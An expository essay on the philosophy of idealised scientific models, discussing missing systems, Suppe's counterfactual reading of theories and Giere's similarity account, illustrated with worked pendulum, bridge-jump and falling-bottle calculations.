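# How to interpret idealised models of systems that do not yet exist

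## What it means to model a system that does not exist

An idealised model is a simplified description in which a system is deliberately given features that no real system has. Physicists describe pendulums that swing without friction, biologists describe infinitely large populations, and economists describe buyers who know everything. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Models and Fictions in Science*, points out that this is odd, because scientists aim to understand the empirical world but often spend their time on things they know are not in it. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1960s about what such descriptions mean and how anyone can learn from them. Engineers who reason about unbuilt machines face a version of the same problem, as do people who write about the risks of future artificial intelligence.

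### Models and their targets

In philosophy of science, a model is something people study to learn about something else, called the target system. In an example from Nguyen and Frigg's *Scientific Representation*, a shipbuilder needs to know how powerful a new engine for the ocean liner SS Monterey must be. She tows a scaled-down ship through a tank, measures the resistance, and translates the result into a claim about the full-sized liner.

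In the other case a stunt planner has to get a car across Tower Bridge in London while the bridge stands half open. He builds nothing. He imagines a perfect sphere moving up an inclined plane in a vacuum, with a second plane facing it across a gap, and uses Newton's laws to find the lowest speed at which the sphere lands safely:

v = √( g l (1 − cos α) / sin 2α )

Here l is the length of the bridge, α the angle of its raised leaves and g the acceleration due to gravity. For a bridge 60 metres long with its leaves at 20 degrees, the answer is about 7.4 metres per second, or 27 km/h.

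Modellers investigate one system to draw conclusions about another, which philosophers call surrogative reasoning. Translating those conclusions can be hard even when the model is a solid object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the example of a ship at 1:100 scale. The real ship need not meet a hundred times the model's resistance, because the relation between the two resistances is nonlinear and complicated, and engineers have to work it out separately.

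A target can be one particular thing, such as the Monterey, or a type of thing, such as car jumps across bridges. A model can be bad and still be a model of its target. Suppose somebody measured the bridge wrongly and its leaves really stand at 40 degrees. The car then needs a speed of about 11.8 metres per second, and a driver who trusts the first figure will fall into the Thames. As Nguyen and Frigg say of a similar mishap, the model was still a model of that jump, though an inaccurate one.

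### The simple pendulum

The standard classroom example is simpler than either of these. Lima and Arun, in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*, describe an ideal pendulum as a particle hanging from a rigid rod that has no mass, with no friction to slow it. Gravity pulls the particle back towards its lowest point, and its angle θ from the vertical obeys the equation

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0

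where L is the length of the rod. This equation has no simple exact solution. For small angles, though, sin θ is almost equal to θ, and if a physicist swaps one for the other the equation becomes easy. The period, meaning the time for one full swing there and back, is then

T = 2π√(L/g)

For a rod of 1 metre and g = 9.81 m/s², the simple formula gives a period of 2.01 seconds. It includes neither the mass of the particle nor the width of the swing, and leaving out the width causes a small error. A correction that Bernoulli found in 1749 multiplies the period by 1 + θ₀²/16, where θ₀ is the largest angle of the swing in radians. At 20 degrees (0.349 radians), this lengthens the period by about 0.8 per cent, so a clock designed with the simple formula would lose roughly 27 seconds an hour if its pendulum swung that far to each side. Lima and Arun give the error of the simple formula as 0.1 per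 cent at 7 degrees, 0.5 per cent at 16 degrees and 15.3 per cent at 90 degrees.

A physicist who describes this pendulum without mentioning the colour of the bob is using abstraction, which means leaving features out without saying anything false about them. The same physicist idealises by saying that the rod has no mass, which is false of every real rod. The philosopher Martin Jones, quoted in Sanchez Dorado's *Abstraction as Strategy*, writes that abstraction "is a matter of complete silence". Stuart and Kozlov (2024) report in *Moving Targets and Models of Nothing* that this way of dividing the two still dominates the literature.

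The division between abstraction and idealisation is harder to apply than it sounds. A textbook author who never mentions the air seems only to leave it out, but anyone who calculates a period from the equation above is treating air resistance as zero, because the equation has no term for it. Some philosophers, including Nancy Cartwright and Uskali Mäki, accept this and allow that an abstraction can be false because it neglects a factor that matters. It seems clearer to keep the stricter usage and count a factor as idealised once somebody calculates as though it were zero.

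Bernoulli's 0.8 per cent correction brings the easy formula closer to the exact behaviour of the same imaginary pendulum. It does not make that pendulum more realistic, since the rod still has no mass and there is still no air. John Norton's distinction between approximation and idealisation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, helps here. Someone who says that the pendulum on the wall has a period of roughly two seconds is approximating, because the statement describes that pendulum inexactly. Someone who calculates its period by imagining a point mass on a massless string is idealising, because they have introduced a second system to stand for the first.

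Getting from that second system back to the wall takes de-idealisation, which means putting the distorted or omitted features back into the model to see whether its result still holds. Lima and Arun did something like the reverse. Earlier experimenters had timed wide swings with stopwatches, and above 35 degrees their measured periods were systematically too long, which Lima and Arun attributed to air damping. Instead of adding drag to the equation, they reduced the drag on the pendulum. They made the bob a narrow lead cylinder of 400 grams, hung it on 1.5 metres of cotton sewing thread (nylon stretched too much), and timed its passes electronically with a laser and a light-sensitive resistor. Their measurements were closer to the exact curve for a pendulum without air. This is good evidence that air, rather than a deeper fault in the model, caused most of the earlier discrepancy.

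Ronald Laymon, in a theory that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, turned this sort of success into a condition. Conclusions about an ideal system carry over to real ones if real systems behave more like the ideal one as their properties get closer to it. The pendulum meets this condition because the error shrinks as the swing narrows and as drag decreases. Other idealisations do not meet it. In the theory of phase transitions, the physics of changes such as boiling, the system at the ideal limit can behave differently from every system that approaches the limit. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argue that some distortions cannot be removed without breaking the whole model, so they cannot be corrected in small steps until the model matches the real system.

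### Missing systems

So there is no ideal pendulum, but physicists go on talking about it as if there were. Thomson-Jones (2007), in *Missing Systems and the Face Value Practice*, gave this situation a name and a definition. A piece of scientific writing or talk describes a missing system when

1. it looks on the surface like an accurate description of an actual, concrete system, or kind of system, in the field under study;
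2. no actual, concrete system fits the description;
3. competent practitioners of the field recognise this from the outset.

The third clause rules out honest error. Ptolemy's astronomy put a motionless Earth at the centre of the heavens. Nothing fits that description, but astronomers who believed it were not describing a missing system in this sense. Fibonacci's model of population growth, in which the animals never die and the food never runs out, does qualify, because people have always known that animals die.

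Thomson-Jones calls the habit of talking and thinking as though such systems existed the face value practice. It is common. Lima and Arun write that an "ideal simple pendulum consists of a particle of mass m", in the same present tense they use for their lead cylinder, and in the next sentence they describe it as oscillating. A student who says that the 1-metre ideal pendulum has a period of 2.01 seconds is marked right and one who says 3 seconds is marked wrong, even though no such pendulum exists to have either period.

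Godfrey-Smith's view, as Stuart and Kozlov report it, is that an idealised description is of an imaginary system that would be concrete if it were real. Such descriptions may all be shorthand for some mathematics, but anyone who says so has to explain why modellers keep talking about things that hang and swing, since equations do neither.

Philosophers also talk about idealised systems as if they existed, and Thomson-Jones asks whether anything entitles them to rely on such talk in their own accounts of science. Suppose a philosopher says that we learn about clocks from the ideal pendulum because clocks resemble it. This explanation assumes that there is an object for clocks to resemble, and it is incomplete until someone says what that object is. Thomson-Jones raises serious difficulties for Ronald Giere's view of models, in which resemblance is central.

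Under the three clauses, a missing system need not be a distorted version of a real one, so modelling it is not necessarily idealisation. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré described a world inside a great sphere of radius R. The temperature is highest at the centre and drops to absolute zero at the boundary, in proportion to R² − r², where r is the distance from the centre. Everything expands and contracts with temperature at the same rate and without delay, so a traveller walking outwards shrinks along with her ruler. Halfway to the boundary she is three-quarters of the size she was at the centre, and nine-tenths of the way there she is less than a fifth. Her steps shorten so fast that she would need infinitely many to reach the edge, and she concludes that her world has none. (The number of steps is proportional to the integral of 1/(R² − r²) from 0 to R, which diverges.) Poincaré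 added a law that bends light into circular paths, and argued that beings who grew up there would find a non-Euclidean geometry the most convenient to use.

Poincaré's passage meets all three clauses of the definition: it reads like a description of a place, no such place exists, and every reader knows this. But it is not an idealisation, because an idealisation distorts something real, and Poincaré had no real sphere to distort.

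### Three ways of being missing

The reason why a system is missing makes a great difference to what could count as evidence about it.

The ideal pendulum is a simplified version of something that exists, so anyone who doubts the formula for its period can time a real pendulum today. If the measured period differs from the calculated one, they can look for the cause in the air, the thread or the width of the swing.

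Poincaré never meant his imaginary world to exist, so a failure to find its shrinking travellers would not count against it. A critic can check whether its laws are consistent and whether the strange geometry follows from them. If the reasoning holds, the example shows that our experience does not force Euclid's geometry on us, because one coherent case is enough to show this, whether or not it resembles anything real.

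Other modelled systems do not exist yet but may later. The stunt planner's jump has not happened, and the Monterey has not sailed with her new engine. In *Models, Fictions, and Conditionals*, Godfrey-Smith (2020) observes that a thought experiment need not be about something deliberately fictional. The person imagining may set aside whether the thing is actual, and if it turns out to be real, "that would be fine". This attitude differs a little from the one in Thomson-Jones's third clause. The stunt planner knows that no such jump has taken place but expects one to, whereas a physicist does not expect a massless rod to exist.

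The planner's case involves two things that do not exist: the sphere in its vacuum, which never will, and the jump, which may. If the crew go ahead, the jump becomes real and the sphere stays imaginary. The planner is then in the same position as the physicist with a pendulum, with an idealised model and a real counterpart to check it against. But the model may never become checkable. The producers could cut the scene, or the crew could raise the leaves to a different angle, in which case the jump would not test his calculation.

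Only the jump itself would settle the planner's question, and the driver wants an answer before then. Until then, the planner must rely on indirect evidence, which in this case is rather good. Physicists have tested Newton's laws on a great many other objects. Film crews have jumped cars over open bridges before, including Tower Bridge itself in the 1975 film *Brannigan*, so other jumps of this type have happened even though this one has not. The planner also knows that one of his idealisations, leaving out drag, makes his model underestimate the speed the car will need. The shipbuilder has even better evidence because most of her ship already exists. For a machine unlike anything before it, there would be little evidence from similar systems, so a prediction would depend much more on general laws and the quality of the argument.

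### What such descriptions say, and what follows from them

Three separate questions arise about any of these cases.

A claim about a system that does not exist can be read in several ways. When the planner says that the sphere leaves the ramp at 7.4 metres per second, he might be stating how something would behave under ideal conditions, as Frederick Suppe held of scientific theories in general. He might also be describing an abstract object, telling a small story, or asserting an if-then sentence. These readings are not interchangeable, since an abstract object, for example, does not obviously leave ramps. Nguyen and Frigg separate the question of what such models are from the question of how a model comes to represent its target. The second question is also harder when the target does not exist yet. The towing-tank model is about the Monterey, but it is less clear what a model of an unbuilt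 machine is about.

The claim "The sphere needs 7.4 metres per second at 20 degrees" is correct, and it stays correct if the bridge's leaves turn out to stand at 40 degrees. The claim "The car needs 7.4 metres per second" would then be false, and dangerously so, because only this claim's truth depends on the car and the bridge. Something other than a sphere must make the first claim correct, since no sphere exists.

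A correct description of an idealised model does not by itself justify beliefs about a real or future system. If a planner models a car on a bridge as a sphere in a vacuum, getting all the algebra right does not justify telling a driver to cross. He also needs some reason to think that the car will behave enough like the sphere in the one respect that matters to the driver, and he cannot get that reason by studying the sphere further.

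## Suppe: how things would behave under ideal conditions

Frederick Suppe holds that a physicist who talks about a frictionless pendulum is saying how a real pendulum would have behaved without friction. In *The Semantic Conception of Theories and Scientific Realism*, Suppe (1989) recalls spending his student summers with General Electric's flight-test group at Edwards Air Force Base, where he installed and calibrated instruments and later worked on computer models of jet engines. When he then read what philosophers had written about the link between theory and measurement, it "bore no resemblance to my experience at G.E."

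### The view he attacked

Suppe argued against the Received View, which Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel developed most fully. They held that one can rewrite any scientific theory as a set of axioms and correspondence rules in a logical language with two vocabularies. Observation terms, such as "blue" and "warmer than", refer to what people can directly observe, while theoretical terms, such as "electron", do not. The axioms contain only theoretical terms, so nobody can test them as they stand. The correspondence rules contain both kinds of term and connect the axioms to observation. One rule might link the average energy of a gas's molecules to the height of a column of mercury.

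Hilary Putnam and Peter Achinstein had already attacked the division into two vocabularies. The word "red" seems to belong to both, because it applies to barns, whose colour anyone can see, and to specks of blood too small to see with the naked eye. In *What's Wrong with the Received View on the Structure of Scientific Theories*, most of which he first published in 1972, Suppe argued that a stubborn defender could answer this objection by replacing "red" with two words, "O-red" for the visible cases and "N-red" for the invisible ones. The results are odd, since smashing the smallest O-red object would leave only N-red pieces, but Suppe saw no way to prove that such a scheme must fail.

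Suppe's own complaint was about the correspondence rules. To get from a falling object to an equation, a physicist designs an experiment, calibrates instruments, corrects the readings for friction, borrows results from other branches of science, and then calculates. The Received View includes all these steps in the correspondence rules, which it counts as part of the theory. So a laboratory that found a better way to time falling bodies would have a new theory of mechanics, which no physicist would say. A badly calibrated clock would be a fault in the theory. Suppe thought the rules merged the task of working out what the object would have done under ideal conditions with the separate task of calculating with the laws.

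Suppe proposed to take the experimental work out of the theory. In his alternative, the semantic conception, a theory is a structure that sentences or equations describe, so two textbooks can present the same theory in different words. Evert Beth, Patrick Suppes and Bas van Fraassen developed versions of the same idea. In mechanics, for example, three numbers give a body's position and three more give its momentum, so 6n numbers fix the state of n bodies at a given moment. Each state is a point in a space of 6n dimensions, and each history is a path through that space. The laws of motion determine which paths are possible.

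### Physical systems

Suppe argues that no science deals with a phenomenon in all its complexity. A physicist who studies falling bodies picks out a few quantities, such as mass, velocity and distance fallen, which Suppe calls parameters, and ignores other properties, such as colour. The physicist then changes what the parameters stand for. "Velocity" now means the velocity the body would have had without friction and with all its mass at a single point, rather than its actual velocity as it falls through the air. Suppe calls both steps abstraction, though in the stricter usage the second is idealisation.

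Suppe calls the result a physical system, by which he means a pattern of behaviour, or a whole sequence of states over time. The name is unfortunate, because such a pattern is not a physical object, nor quite an imaginary one. If someone drops the same bottle from 20 metres and then from 45, the two falls correspond to two physical systems.

Classical mechanics suits this treatment so well that Suppe worried about making the case too easy for himself, and he added examples from elsewhere:

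- Boyle's law and Charles's law describe ideal gases, but engineers use them for real ones.
- The valence theory of chemical reactions describes how perfectly pure substances combine. Every real sample contains some impurity, and with good quality control chemists can treat it as though it did not.
- The genetic theory of natural selection treats a population of animals as a population of genotypes, whose proportions change only with reproductive rates, barriers to breeding and a few other factors.
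- Stimulus-response theories in psychology describe individuals whose behaviour depends on nothing except stimuli, responses and schedules of reinforcement.

Some of these examples fit Suppe's account better than others. A chemist can purify a sample further and estimate how much impurity remains. It is much less clear how to correct an actual rat's behaviour to get that of a rat governed only by its reinforcement schedule. Suppe concedes that only the strictest laboratory control brings a real rat anywhere near the ideal, but his account of how theories relate to the world depends on scientists having corrections of this kind.

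### The milk bottle

Suppe uses the example of a milk bottle falling to the ground. He gives no figures, so suppose that the bottle falls 20 metres from rest and that its terminal speed, at which air resistance would balance its weight, is 30 metres per second. Suppose also that air resistance grows with the square of the speed, which is a fair assumption for an object of this size. The bottle then lands at about 17.8 metres per second. In a vacuum it would have landed at √(2gh) = √(2 × 9.81 × 20) ≈ 19.8 metres per second.

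A careless experimenter would compare the two numbers and report that Newton's mechanics is out by 10 per cent. Nobody does this, because the 19.8 was never a claim about how fast a bottle lands in air. The experimenter first has to correct the reading. If v is the measured speed, w the terminal speed and u the speed the bottle would have reached in a vacuum, then

u² = −w² ln(1 − v²/w²)

With v = 17.83 and w = 30, this gives u = 19.8 metres per second. The formula does not use the height of the drop. This matters because an experimenter who calculated the corrected figure as √(2gh) would only be comparing the prediction with itself.

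Suppe calls the corrected figure "hard" data, meaning that scientists treat it as unproblematic while they apply the theory. The figure describes the physical system, but no instrument has recorded it. Suppe acknowledges that the correction is counterfactual, since it gives the speed at which the bottle would have fallen if it had been a point mass in a vacuum. Experimenters justify the figure by measurement, the design of the experiment and what they know about air.

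The experimenter can then calculate how fast the bottle would be going if it had another 25 metres to fall. The laws of mechanics give √(19.8² + 2 × 9.81 × 25), or 29.7 metres per second. Suppe says this calculation involves no counterfactual inference, because the experimenter is only working out what the equations imply for a given starting state.

To say something about the real bottle again, the experimenter reverses the correction:

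v² = w² (1 − e^(−u²/w²))

Correcting for air resistance lowers the bottle's predicted speed at the foot of a 45-metre tower from 29.7 to 23.7 metres per second, which is what a speed gun should show. The correction is larger than for the shorter drop because a faster bottle meets more resistance. Without it, the prediction would be 25 per cent too high, even though the mechanics were correct.

Suppe keeps the correction separate from the calculation, so he can say what went wrong when a prediction fails. Suppose the experimenter believes that the bottle's terminal speed is 25 metres per second when it is really 30. The correction then turns a reading of 17.8 into 21.1 instead of 19.8, and gravity looks too strong. A second drop, from 45 metres, helps to find the cause. The same mistaken correction turns 23.7 into about 38, where the laws give 29.7. The error grows from 6 to 28 per cent, and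 no single value of g fits both drops. The experimenter therefore has good reason to suspect the figure for air resistance and measure it again, and can leave the laws of motion unchanged. According to Suppe, scientists need to change the theory only when they cannot blame the failure on the move from phenomena to physical system. On the Received View, the faulty drag figure would be part of the correspondence rules, so correcting it would mean changing the theory.

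The separation is less clean than the example suggests. The correction formula uses Newton's second law to relate weight and drag to the bottle's motion. The drop is therefore a reasonable test of whether gravity pulls equally hard all the way down, but a poor test of the second law, which the experimenter has already used to prepare the data. Suppe admits in his notes that the move from phenomena to physical system involves many more steps, and that "hard" data is too simple a notion. Data can also stop counting as hard, because scientists whose predictions keep failing may question data they had trusted.

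A more basic objection, from a blogger's *Review of Suppe*, is that if the link between theory and physical system is pure calculation, then Suppe's two stages repeat the old division between axioms and correspondence rules, and he has merely stopped counting the rules as part of the theory. The reviewer adds that Suppe could have made his best points while still treating theories as sets of statements. Chakravartty (2001), in *The semantic or model-theoretic view of theories and scientific realism*, raises a related worry about the idea that theories are structures independent of language. Anyone who thinks a theory is true of the world must be able to state what it claims, in equations or in words, and that requires language.

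Both objections seem right about structures and language, but neither does much to weaken the milk bottle example. Whether a theory is a set of sentences or a set of paths through a space, someone still has to get from 17.8 to 19.8, and the reasons for trusting that step differ from the reasons for trusting the algebra. Suppe also interprets the step as leading to a claim about what would have happened, an interpretation that Carnap's rules did not give it.

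### True, but not literally

A textbook states in the indicative that a body dropped from 20 metres lands at 19.8 metres per second. Suppe therefore reads the sentence as subjunctive. He holds that theories are "not literally true", though they can be true as accounts of what would happen, and calls his position quasi-realism. Van Fraassen defines a scientific realist as someone who wants a literally true story of what the world is like. Suppe accepts with good humour that his position is not realism by that definition.

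Suppe's reading appeals to anyone puzzled by missing systems, because it seems not to need them. The claim about 19.8 metres per second is about what the milk bottle, which exists, would have done in a vacuum, so it doesn't require a second, imaginary bottle. Thomson-Jones takes up this part of Suppe's view and reads statements about models as conditionals, whereas Giere still treats the model as an object and links it to the world by resemblance.

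Suppe does not keep strictly to either view. In one sentence he describes physical systems both as "replicas of phenomena", which are things, and as "characterizations of how the phenomena would have behaved", which are statements about things. For the bottle it hardly matters which he meant, since anybody who wants to avoid the replica can talk about the bottle itself.

### Cases nobody has observed

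Suppe wants a theory to cover every case that could arise, including bottles dropped from heights no one has tried. He explains this by sorting physical systems into classes.

The widest class contains every behaviour that the theory's parameters can describe. It includes a bottle that falls for a second, hovers, and then drifts upwards, which is logically possible. Suppe sets aside behaviours that conflict with theories scientists already accept. Of the rest, only some are causally possible, meaning that they correspond to phenomena someone could observe in a causally possible universe. He defines such a universe, roughly, as one that obeys all the laws scientists take for granted when they apply the theory. His fuller definition, quoted in *Review of Suppe*, counts a physical system as causally possible when some phenomenon would behave that way if the ideal conditions held and it were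 "influenced only by the selected parameters".

The theory's laws pick out the class of all behaviours that satisfy its equations. For Suppe, the theory is empirically true if this class is identical to the class of causally possible systems. A theory can therefore be false because it rules out something that could happen or because it allows something that could not. By this standard, Newton's mechanics is strictly false, because its equations set no upper limit on speed and so allow a milk bottle to travel faster than light. Suppe allows for such cases by recognising that scientists often make a weaker claim for a theory, for instance that it is a simplification or a promising first approximation.

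On this definition, mechanics covers a bottle that nobody ever drops from a height of 31.7 metres as much as one that somebody does drop. Van Fraassen, who holds a rival version of the semantic conception, disagrees. He thinks that accepting a theory means believing only that it is right about actual observable phenomena, although he includes all of them, "past, present, or future". If an engineer designs a bridge and a builder later puts it up, both philosophers judge mechanics by how the bridge behaves. If nobody builds it, Suppe still thinks there is a fact about how it would have behaved that the theory gets right or wrong, but van Fraassen thinks people can accept the theory without believing this. Most engineers reason as Suppe does when they reject a design because it would have collapsed.

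Claims of this sort can cause trouble outside the laboratory. "Theoretical Perspectives on Closure", the ninth chapter of Suppe's book, began as a contribution to a Hastings Center project in June 1980. "Closure" there means the end of a controversy, not the isolation of a physical system. Suppe examined public disputes about science, such as the one over nuclear power, in which factual questions are mixed with moral and political ones. He approached them through his account of teleological laws, which describe systems directed towards a goal, and he thought the same account helped explain how engineers apply scientific theories.

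Suppe titled the chapter's first part "Counterfactual Confusions", and his general account makes it easy to construct an example. An engineer calculates that a reactor will shut down safely, using a model in which every valve opens when it should. A critic replies that valves stick. The engineer rechecks the calculation, finds no error, and concludes that the critic does not understand the physics. The critic concludes that the engineer is lying. Yet the engineer may be right about how the plant would behave if the valves worked, and the critic may be right that valves stick. They could get further by asking how often valves stick and what the plant does when one sticks, since they need those answers to turn the engineer's result into a claim about the plant.

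### A machine that nobody has built

A model of a milk bottle can be checked against the bottle. At General Electric, Suppe also worked on a problem in which part of the object did not yet exist. His group wanted to know whether computer models could replace some test flights when engineers had to judge a proposed change to the afterburner of the J-79 jet engine. The rest of the engine already existed, and engineers could estimate a model's error by comparing its figures with measurements for the existing afterburner. They would then have to assume that the alteration did not change the size of the error very much.

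The bottle can be altered in the same way. Suppose a dairy has designed but not yet made a bottle with the old shape and weight but thinner glass, so that it presents twice the area to the air. The calculation for a vacuum still gives 19.8 metres per second for a drop of 20 metres. The equations work just as well with a starting state taken from the drawings as with a measured one.

The dairy cannot measure the new bottle's landing speed or terminal speed, so it has to estimate the terminal speed using fluid mechanics. If the shape and weight stay the same and the area doubles, terminal speed falls by a factor of √2, here from 30 to 21.2 metres per second. With that figure, the correction gives a landing speed of about 16.2 metres per second. This is a sensible estimate, but it assumes that air flows round the new bottle much as it flowed round the old one. The assumption fails if the lighter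 glass makes the bottle tumble as it falls. If the true terminal speed is anywhere between 20 and 40 metres per second, the landing speed is between 15.8 and 18.7, while the landing speed without air resistance remains 19.8.

Borrowing from existing theories is legitimate. Suppe (1974), in *Theories and phenomena*, argued that scientists apply theories through local "theories of the experiment", which convert data about actual phenomena into data about what the phenomena would be under ideal conditions, and that they can generate these local theories from others already available. Even with a bottle in hand, most physicists would look up how air resistance varies with speed before trying to discover it themselves, but they would then drop the bottle. Two drops from different heights were enough to expose a wrong terminal speed, and a third would have tested the new value. The dairy can't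 run such tests until someone makes its bottle, so a mistake in what it borrows will stay hidden until then.

Suppe's definition of a physical system is also harder to apply here, because it makes a physical system a replica of phenomena, and an unbuilt machine has not produced any. He can answer that the phenomena need only be possible, since his causally possible systems include behaviour that no one ever observes. That seems enough to give claims about the machine a meaning, but they are now counterfactual in two ways. A claim about the old bottle concerns what that object would have done without air. For the new bottle, we must also suppose that it exists, and somebody has to decide which object that is. The drawings specify its shape and weight but may not specify flaws in the glass, which could greatly affect what happens when it lands.

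A modeller can borrow numerical values from existing systems more easily than a choice of parameters. Physicists confidently leave colour out of the mechanics of falling bodies because objects of every colour have fallen and colour has never made any difference. The dairy can rely on this experience because its new bottle is still a bottle. An engineer whose machine works on a new principle has much less experience to rely on. The engineer can choose a few parameters, write down laws for them and calculate correctly, but still leave out something important. Measurements on machines of the same kind would normally reveal the omission, but no such machines exist yet.

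## Giere: models that resemble real things

Ronald Giere treated the textbook pendulum as an abstract object that the pendulums in real clocks resemble. In *Explaining Science* (1988) he argued that a scientific theory consists of a population of such models together with theoretical hypotheses, which are claims that a real system is similar to a model in stated respects and to a stated degree.

*How Models Are Used to Represent Reality* (Giere, 2004) describes how a physicist arrives at such a claim. Newton's second law relates force to mass and acceleration but does not specify what counts as a force, so the physicist does not yet know where to look for one. The physicist then adds a condition, F = −kx, where x is the distance from the resting position and k measures how strongly the force pulls back. This defines the simple harmonic oscillator, which could model a weight on a spring, a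 pendulum with a small swing, the free end of a beam, or a two-atom molecule.

For a pendulum of mass m and length L, k is mg/L. The period of any such oscillator is 2π√(m/k), so the mass cancels and leaves 2π√(L/g). So far the physicist has only defined a model and worked out what follows from it. There is nothing to measure until somebody claims that a particular pendulum behaves much like the model.

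Giere thought of these abstract objects as things people make. He compared them to a plan for a trip to the supermarket, with a shopping list. The plan is not the trip itself, nor is it the words on the list, since the shopper could describe the same plan in other words. He thought a harmonic oscillator was no more mysterious than such a plan, although it is usually more complicated.

### A hypothesis about a clock

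One of Giere's own examples is that the positions and velocities of the Earth and Moon are "very close" to those of two particles in a Newtonian model. He leaves open how close that is. A fuller hypothesis, about the pendulum of a longcase clock, might read:

> While the clock in the hall is running, its pendulum is similar to a simple pendulum 0.994 metres long that swings 2 degrees to each side where g is 9.81 m/s². Their periods agree to within 0.5 per cent. If they start a swing together, their angles stay within a tenth of a degree of each other throughout the swing.

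The hypothesis specifies a real system, a model, two respects in which they are alike, and a degree of likeness for each. The model's period is 2.000 seconds. Suppose the clock's owner times a hundred swings of the real pendulum and gets an average of 1.992 seconds. The difference is 0.4 per cent, so the claim about the period is true. The rod could account for nearly all of this difference. If it is uniform and weighs a twentieth as much as the bob, it shortens the period by about 0.4 per cent, because its mass hangs, on average, only half as far down as the bob. The hypothesis does not include the claim that the clock's rod has no mass, so the real rod's weight does not refute it.

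The clock and the model also both keep swinging, a similarity that the hypothesis leaves out. The model keeps swinging because it has no friction. The clock has plenty of friction, but a falling weight gives the pendulum a small push at each swing and replaces the lost energy. If the owner forgets to wind the clock, the pendulum slows and stops, and the resemblance ends. A claim of similarity can therefore be true even when the two things work differently, so anyone who wants to rely on it under new conditions needs to know why they are alike.

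### Similarity instead of truth

"The period is 2π√(L/g)" is false as a law about all pendulums. Philosophers have tried to rescue such laws by adding "other things being equal", but Giere thought this made matters worse, because nobody can list all the other things, and without a complete list the law is only trivially true. He kept the simple sentence as part of the description of a model, of which it is true. The qualifications then concern where the model applies and how exactly. A clockmaker who accepts this can rely on the figure of 0.5 per cent without a theory of how a false law can be nearly true.

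Giere also hoped to avoid an old dispute about whether terms such as "electron" refer to anything real. He argued that scientists compare models, rather than statements, with the world, so a model's fit matters rather than a statement's truth. Toon (2012), in *Similarity and Scientific Representation*, replies that theoretical hypotheses are themselves statements. For example, on Giere's account, Crick and Watson used their metal and cardboard model to represent DNA by stating hypotheses about features such as base pairs and bonding angles, so it still matters whether those terms refer to anything.

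Giere concedes part of this in a footnote. One can always describe testing a model as finding out whether a statement about a period is true, and he says he cannot rule this out, though he prefers his own description. His gain therefore seems smaller than he hoped, since "The clock's period is within 0.5 per cent of 2.000 seconds" is an ordinary true statement. But his view does explain how somebody can assert this statement without believing that the pendulum law is true of the clock.

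### The user and the purpose

Giere's later papers give a larger role to the people who use models. His 2004 formula is "S uses X to represent W for purposes P", where S is a scientist or a group, X is usually a model, and W is some part of the real world. Giere adds in *An Agent-Based Conception of Models and Scientific Representation* (2008; published in a journal in 2010) that the users must intend to represent something, so a model does not represent a thing just by being similar to it.

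Which similarities are worth having in a model depends on its purpose. Physicists treat water as a collection of molecules when they study diffusion and as a continuous fluid when they study its flow through pipes. Giere sees no conflict between the two models. He still gives the molecular model priority on the question of what water really is, because a theory of molecules could in principle explain why the fluid model works, while no fluid model could explain the jittery movement of pollen grains suspended in water.

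The clock also shows, on a smaller scale, that how closely a model must resemble its target depends on its use. An error of 0.4 per cent hardly matters to a clockmaker deciding how long a rod to cut, because a nut under the bob lets the clockmaker lower it later by the 8 millimetres or so that would correct the period. The same error is serious for someone who wants to catch a train, since an uncorrected clock would gain nearly six minutes a day. The model is equally similar to the pendulum in both cases, but only the clockmaker can accept a tolerance of 0.5 per cent.

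In *Informational versus functional theories of scientific representation*, Chakravartty (2010) contrasts theories that emphasise objective relations, such as similarity, with theories that emphasise what people do with representations. He describes the conflict between them as only apparent. Giere's formula has room for both, because the difference between 1.992 and 2.000 is objective but someone has to decide whether it matters.

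### Is similarity too easy to find?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman objected that anything is similar to anything else in some respect. For example, Toon points out that the letters "D.N.A." on a printed page and a DNA molecule both contain carbon and are both less than 5 centimetres long, but nobody would call the letters a model of the molecule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Giere agreed that a claim of similarity is empty until somebody specifies respects and degrees. This is a reasonable answer if the specification comes early enough, because someone who measures the clock first and then looks for a respect in which it matches the model will always find one. Frigg and Nguyen (2017) endorse Stephen Downes's requirement that users be able to state the relevant similarity before they make the comparison.

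Goodman also pointed out that similarity is symmetric, while representation usually is not. A passport photograph represents its owner, who does not represent the photograph. One reply is that people can judge similarity asymmetrically. Amos Tversky and Itamar Gati found that their subjects rated North Korea as more similar to China than China was to North Korea. But Frigg and Nguyen observe that this does not help much, because North Korea still does not represent China.

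The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill, and the trail is not a picture of him. In another case, which Frigg and Nguyen take from Mauricio Suárez, a man disguises himself perfectly as Pope Innocent X. He looks like Velázquez's portrait of the pope, but it is still not a portrait of him.

Giere's later account handles these cases by requiring that someone use the model to represent a chosen target. It also allows for bad models, because a false hypothesis is still about its target.

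Frigg and Nguyen argue that if the user's choice makes the model a representation, then similarity does not, so this answer leaves similarity as "an idle wheel" in the explanation. Suárez likewise stresses that scientists use a great variety of means to represent things. Toon doubts that even a user with a stated similarity and a purpose is enough for representation. For example, a customer in a showroom inspects one car, learns that another came off the same production line, and concludes that the second has a similar engine and top speed. She has picked out similarities and used them to learn something, but neither car represents the other.

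One could also require that the model stand for its target, but Toon has a further example. Suppose a teacher picks toy blocks at random to stand for molecules, and the block for methane happens to be a tetrahedron, like the arrangement of bonds in methane. The teacher could notice the similarity and still use the block only as a counter. The block becomes something like a scale model only when people start to treat its shape, but not its colour, as information about the molecule.

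These objections show that Giere did not fully explain what makes something a model of something else. They are much weaker against similarity as a standard of accuracy, a role Frigg and Nguyen consider separately. The clock's owner already knows which clock the model represents and wants to know how far to trust the model.

### A pendulum without a length

Thomson-Jones raises a difficulty that also affects accuracy. The textbook pendulum has a length and swings, but only things in space and time can have lengths or swing. If Giere's model is an abstract object, it is not in space or time, so it cannot have the properties that the textbook gives it. The hypothesis about the clock was supposed to compare the model's period with the clock's, but it now seems that only the clock has a period.

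Scale models do not have this problem. Crick and Watson's metal plates had real angles between them, and a miniature ship in a towing tank has a real length. Giere counted it as an advantage that his view covered physical and abstract models in the same way, but this objection applies only to abstract ones. He also wrote that the object defined by a set of principles has all and only the characteristics that the principles specify, so if they specify that it swings, it must be an abstract object that moves.

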